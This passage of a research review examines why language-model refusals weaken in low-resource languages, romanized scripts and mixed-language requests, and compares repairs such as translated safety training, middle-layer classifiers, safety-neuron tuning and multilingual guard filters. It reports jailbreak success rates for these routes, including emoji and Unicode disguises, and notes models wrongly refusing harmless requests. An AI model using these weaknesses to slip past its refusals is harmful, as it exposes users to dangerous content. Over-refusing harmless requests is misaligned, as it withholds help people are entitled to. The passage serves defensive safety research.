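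The closed models understood far more, and they gave harmful answers more often. They were also worse at deciding what to fetch. They fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo.

The study then used a language model to sort the answers that were not harmful. In English, 70.1% of the small models' non-harmful answers were refusals. In Igbo, only 27.3% were refusals, and 71.1% were unusable. For the closed models, refusals were still the largest group in Igbo, at 65.6%. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, but the difference between the two groups of models is large.

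### Comparing only the requests a model understood

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compared Gemini's refusal rates on differently translated versions of the same requests. Across all requests, the rates differed by 5.3 points in both Spanish and Chinese. To remove the effect of incomprehension, the paper also compared only the requests that Gemini had interpreted correctly in both versions. The gap was then 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese. Incomprehension therefore can't easily explain the gap, although the Spanish result was no longer statistically significant.

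This selection can introduce its own bias. The requests a model still understands after translation may be the bluntest ones, with the most familiar harmful words, and the model is also more likely to refuse those. The study therefore uses the comparison to check its main result rather than replace it.

*SpeechJBB* (2026) tested nine models on spoken requests without selecting among them, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer was harmful and on topic. When speakers switched between languages, deflections of harmless requests rose from 4.6% to 16.7%, so the models were understanding less. That alone should have made harmful answers less common, but they rose from 16.4% to 20.9%, which suggests that switching languages also weakened the models' refusal of requests they did understand.

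## Attempts to repair the gap, and what they show about its cause

Repair experiments give some of the best evidence on why refusal fails, but a repair can also work by compensating for a fault it doesn't fix. For example, a filter that blocks a request before it reaches the model will work whatever is wrong with the model, so its success does not show why refusal failed.

Researchers learn more from a repair if they also check how many harmless requests the model now refuses, and whether it refuses harmful requests more reliably in languages or scripts that the repair left out. Several studies test left-out languages, but they rarely count refusals of harmless requests.

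### More safety training in more languages

The obvious repair is to translate the safety examples. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tried this on the version of Llama 2 7B without safety training. They used machine translation to extend an English dataset of better and worse answers to four other high-resource languages and five low-resource ones: Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu. They trained one version of the model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and further trained another with reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores the answers.

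The table also includes Meta's own chat version, which had far more training in languages that Meta hasn't disclosed. The rates of harmful answers count only relevant ones.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Relevant, high-resource | Relevant, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
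| Reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful responses by 20 points in high-resource languages but by only about 10 in low-resource ones, although the training data was balanced across languages. Reinforcement learning had almost no effect in the low-resource languages, partly because the reward model was no better than chance at picking the better of two answers in them. It was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% in high-resource languages.

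Shen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck is pretraining, where the model saw too little text in these languages. Their direct test of this is weak. They repeated the supervised fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, and the harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both groups of languages. If a shortage of text in low-resource languages caused the gap, the extra pretraining should have narrowed it, unless most of the added text was in high-resource languages.

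The relevance figures are better evidence. Even after supervised fine-tuning, the model gave a relevant answer to only 28.2% of the requests in low-resource languages. It could barely read or write these languages, and training it on a set of refusals is unlikely to fix that.

Models that read more languages respond much better to the same treatment. In the Self-Defence experiment of 2023, about 15 harmful examples per language were enough to more than halve ChatGPT's harmful answers. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, used 100 examples in each of seven languages to train Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, which already had safety training aimed mainly at English (or, for Qwen, English and Chinese). Each example was a harmful request x with a safe answer and an unsafe one. They first measured how strongly a model preferred the safe answer, averaging over the N tokens of each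 answer:

gap = log P(safe answer | x) / N(safe) − log P(unsafe answer | x) / N(unsafe)

For Llama, the gap was 1.58 in English, 0.36 in Chinese and 0.05 in Swahili. MPO, their training method, pulls the gap in each language toward the one the original model had for the same request in English, by minimizing:

(β × gap in the target language − original gap in English)²

The constant β was 1 or 1.5. A second term keeps the model's internal state on English requests close to what it was before training. The table compares attack success rates for MPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains on the translated answers without using the English gap as a target. The requests come from MultiJail, a set that native speakers translated for Deng and colleagues.

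| Model and training | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 14.6% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 6.4% | 15.9% | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MPO | 2.2% | 4.8% | 12.4% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 2.5% | 14.6% | 20.3% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, DPO | 2.2% | 10.8% | 23.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MPO | 0.6% | 7.0% | 16.5% | 7.9% |

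Like ChatGPT, Llama must already have understood many of the requests. In the DPO row, the same data left Llama's Swahili rate unchanged, so adding Swahili examples isn't sufficient by itself. The English target mattered too. When Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the original model's much smaller Swahili gap, Llama's average rate rose from 31.9% to 44.5%.

MPO also helped on requests that mix up to ten languages, which were absent from its training data. Attack success on these requests fell from 18.1% to 1.6% for Llama and from 4.8% to 1.9% for Gemma. Qwen also improved but stayed much worse in Bengali and Swahili, where it often wrote text unrelated to the request. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's weaker command of those languages, which fits what happened with Llama 2.

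An irrelevant answer counted as a successful attack in these tests. Some of the drop may therefore come from models that used to answer off topic in Swahili and now refuse, which is an improvement, but a smaller one than it appears from the figures.

General ability held up. Llama's average score on math problems in the six other languages rose from 40.1% to 44.7%, and its score on knowledge questions fell from 45.4% to 44.7%. These tests would detect a model that refused everything, but not one that had started refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

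They would also miss refusals unrelated to danger. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri read answers to harmless tasks in South Asian languages and found stock apologies, some in English, and refusals on the false grounds that the user had supplied no text. A repair that made such refusals more common could look like a success on harmful requests.

### Training on meaning inside the model

Translating safety examples into every language is impractical, so some researchers try to attach refusal to whatever the model's internal states have in common across languages. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer where this common part is largest. They ran the same requests through a model in several languages and measured whether the activations at each layer clustered more by meaning or by language. Activations clustered by language in the early and late layers, and by meaning around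 the middle. Clustering by meaning peaked at layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and between 44% and 68% of the way through the layers in seven models.

LASA, the resulting method, has two further steps:

1. Train a small classifier on that layer's activations to label requests harmful or harmless.
2. Fine-tune the model to use the label. If the classifier flags a request, the model receives an added sentence stating that the request is harmful and that it should refuse in the user's language.

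The training data was only in English, Chinese and Korean. The table shows attack success on MultiJail for two languages left out of training, and the average over ten languages. LASA builds on KTO, an ordinary preference-training method. The team retrained MPO on the same three languages.

| Model and training | Swahili | Bengali | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 46% | 39% | 21.0% |
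| Llama 3.1 8B, KTO | 19% | 9% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MPO | 28% | 14% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LASA | 8% | 5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 56% | 27% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, KTO | 57% | 11% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MPO | 46% | 16% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LASA | 13% | 5% | 2.5% |

Ordinary safety training carried over to other languages further than the mismatched generalization hypothesis might suggest. KTO without any Bengali examples cut Llama's Bengali rate from 39% to 9%. The exception was Qwen in Swahili, where KTO made no difference but LASA lowered the rate to 13%. LASA's classifier had never seen Swahili, so it must have relied on information that Qwen already computed but that KTO did not tie to refusal. Aziz and colleagues' calibrated classifier provides similar evidence for Qwen and Gemma.

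The choice of layer for the classifier also affected the results. With the classifier on Llama's last layer, where activations cluster by language, the average rate was 8.0%, worse than with KTO alone.

The Swahili result needs some caution. The judge, GPT-4o, counted any answer without unsafe content as safe, so a model that drifted off topic in Swahili would look repaired. (MPO's tests used the opposite rule, so rates from the two studies aren't comparable.) In a human check of 200 answers, the judge was right 96.5% of the time overall but only 80% of the time in Swahili. The rates also appear to be based on only about 100 requests per language.

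Yang and colleagues report that scores on general tests stayed about the same, but they don't report how often harmless requests were refused. This matters because a classifier that flagged every Swahili request would produce the same drop in attack success. They did measure how accurately the classifier distinguished harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones. Among Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, this accuracy rose with the model's score on a general knowledge test in Swahili, then leveled off. The repair therefore seems to depend on how well the model understands the language.

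In its one test on disguised text, LASA cut the success rate of attacks on Llama from 29% to 3% when harmful requests were rewritten with emoji that stand directly for words, and from 33% to 11% when the emoji were looser and the reader had to infer their meaning. ORPO, an ordinary training method, did as well on the direct versions and better on the loose ones (4%), so this result gives no special support to training on the middle layer.

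Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, looked for individual neurons instead of a layer. For each of six languages (English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali), they ranked neurons by how much more strongly each responded to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, and kept the top 5,000. The neurons on all six lists formed the "safety kernel", which made up 0.12% of the neurons examined in Qwen3 8B and 0.15% in Llama 3.1 8B.

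Switching the kernel off raised Qwen's average attack success rate from 16.4% to 69.1% and Llama's from 26.5% to 71.6%. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed little. Refusal in all six languages therefore depends on some of the same neurons, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' findings on the refusal direction.

Next, the team recorded the kernel's average activity during English and Chinese refusals and added that average while the model processed other languages. Attack success fell from 20.2% to 12.0% for Qwen but only from 36.0% to 30.7% for Llama. If the kernel's inactivity in those languages were the only problem, attack success should have fallen further, though the added average may also have been less effective because it is a cruder signal than the model's own.

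Finally, they fine-tuned each model on harmful requests paired with safe answers, while allowing only the kernel's outputs to change.

| Training | Qwen3 8B, attack success | Qwen3 8B, math | Llama 3.1 8B, attack success | Llama 3.1 8B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 56.0% | 26.5% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.5% | 44.4% | 4.7% | 38.1% |
| Kernel only | 7.5% | 58.0% | 5.3% | 46.1% |

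Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered scores on a multilingual math test by about 9 to 12 points, and the restricted version avoided nearly all of that loss. But the training examples described are all harmful requests with safe answers, which could teach a model to refuse too much. Xie and colleagues did not report how often the model refused harmless requests.

Attack success also fell in five languages not used to find the kernel (Vietnamese, Javanese, German, Japanese and Russian), from 18.7% to 4.8% on average for Llama and from 14.4% to 9.0% for Qwen. The fine-tuning data was multilingual, and the paper does not state whether it included those five, so this isn't clear evidence that the improvement extends to languages outside the fine-tuning data.

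### Separate filters

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) built a filter, or guard model, for 100 languages using safety examples in only 13. They started from XLM-R, a small text-reading model whose pretraining covered all 100. They sorted the languages into eight groups by how similarly XLM-R represented them, then trained the filter on one or two well-resourced languages from each group.

The larger version of the filter averaged an F1 score of 86.3 in English on six safety benchmarks. In 11 lower-resource languages left out of training, it scored from 82.6 (Icelandic) to 86.3 (Javanese), with 83.9 in Hausa and 84.1 in Sinhala.

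A smaller experiment shows more directly that a language's own safety examples can matter little. On Sindhi, a filter trained only on Hindi scored 86.1, while one trained only on Sindhi scored 85.6. On Assamese, the Hindi filter scored 83.9 and the Assamese one scored 84.7. A classifier can apparently learn what counts as harmful in a language from a related language, if pretraining has covered the first one well.

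The same may not hold across scripts. When Kabir and colleagues trained their BanglaShield classifier only on Bangla script, it did badly on Bangla written in Latin letters. Bansal and Mishra report no tests of CREST on romanized text, although it did well on requests that switch between languages, with an F1 score of 92.5.

High F1 scores can also hide a filter that blocks too much. Some of the benchmarks, such as HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so wrongly flagging a harmless one costs nothing. JailbreakBench's set of behaviors has as many harmless requests as harmful ones, on similar topics. A filter that flagged everything in an evenly split set would have perfect recall and 50% precision:

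F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

On that set, CREST scored 78.1 in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai. The last two scores are barely better than what flagging everything would score. Similarly, CREST scored 69.8 on XSTest, which tests whether a filter wrongly blocks harmless questions that sound dangerous, and flagging everything would score about 62. The near-equal averages across languages therefore mostly reflect how well CREST catches harmful text.

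Most of the tests outside English were machine translations, which may be easier than text people write themselves. Bansal and Mishra, who work for an AI security company, acknowledge that CREST did worse on a benchmark based on local culture, where its larger version scored 56.8.

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides a test and training set for ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Twi, Wolof and Zulu. Each scenario has two harmful and two harmless prompts, so a filter can't classify them all correctly from the topic alone. The English prompts were machine-translated, and annotators for each language checked the translations.

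Nearly half of the existing filters scored 53.1 or lower at telling safe from unsafe prompts. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the others mostly flagged harmless ones. A filter with 270 million parameters, trained on an expanded version of the data, was competitive with much larger models. Its training data included examples in all ten languages, so its results don't show whether training carries over to languages missing from the data.

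The study also examined how chat models answer the prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it handled the risk and for the quality of its language.

| Model | Risk handling, African languages | Risk handling, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
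| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The weaker models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their answer was broken, incomplete or irrelevant. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance". It resembles the off-topic responses that Bin Safi found in Arabizi.

They then fine-tuned two small models, Tiny Aya Earth and AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, on prompts paired with suitable refusals or helpful replies. After training, both models less often failed to assist merely by accident and more often properly refused or redirected the request. Tiny Aya Earth also got better at labeling African-language prompts safe or unsafe. Its F1 score rose from 75.5 to 86.8, even though the training examples contained no such labels.

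The models learned from the same examples both to write better Hausa or Zulu and to refuse in that language, so they could originally have lacked safety training, language ability or both. The risk scores also combine results for harmful and harmless prompts, so they don't show how often the models wrongly refused.

### Cleaning the input first

Another approach changes the text rather than the model. In Bin Safi's test, models decoded a request before answering it, which restored many refusals in ITRANS but few in Arabizi.

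*Say It Differently* (2025) tested a more general version of this repair on style, such as emotional or manipulative phrasing. GPT-4.1 rewrote each request in neutral language before the target model saw it. On HarmBench requests, attack success fell from 19.5% to 5.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 28.5% to 5.5% for Grok 4. The paper treats this as evidence that style causes much of the problem. That is plausible, but GPT-4.1 also has safety training and might soften a harmful request while rewriting it.

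Simple text-cleaning rules take less compute than a second model, but they only catch what their designers expected. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested attempts to steer a model's choice among listed options. A cleaning program fixed in advance reduced the success rate of Unicode tricks from 34.9% to 23.7%, while one written with knowledge of such tricks reduced it to 1.5%.

Nobody seems to have tested whether repairing mojibake or converting a legacy font to Unicode restores refusals, although software for both exists. Such a test should also include harmless messages, because cleaning sometimes strips characters that a language needs, and a model might then misread or refuse an ordinary question.

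### Experiments that vary the training data

Repairing a finished model can't show whether noise in its pretraining data caused the gap. No published experiment appears to vary that noise and then measure refusal, although a few come close.

*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) corrupted pretraining text at several levels for models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters. It mainly measured how well the models then predicted clean text and did not focus on refusals.

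*Safety Pretraining* (2025) measured attack success, but it varied how harmful the pretraining text was, not how corrupted it was. Models trained only on the safest text were less safe than models trained on everything, probably because they had never seen unsafe material. Adding unsafe text that had been rewritten responsibly, and then examples of refusals, made them safer. Changing the pretraining data can therefore affect safety, but filtering out more harmful text doesn't always help.

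The closest thing to a noise experiment on safety training data is a change of translator. Zhao and colleagues translated their examples with three versions of the NLLB translation model, from 600 million to 3.3 billion parameters. Results from the standard training methods varied considerably with translation quality, while MPO gave the best results at every level. Yang and colleagues compared GPT-4o, Google Translate and NLLB, and the average attack success rate against Llama trained with LASA stayed between 1.4% and 1.9%. But they translated into Chinese and Korean, which all three translators handle well, so the noise can't have varied much.

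A direct test would vary both pretraining and safety training. Researchers could pretrain one model with plenty of romanized Hindi and another with none, then safety-train one copy of each with romanized examples and one without. If mismatched generalization is the cause, the model trained on romanized Hindi only in pretraining should give on-topic harmful answers most often. The models pretrained without it should mostly misunderstand the requests, unless they can work out the spelling from their other training in Hindi.
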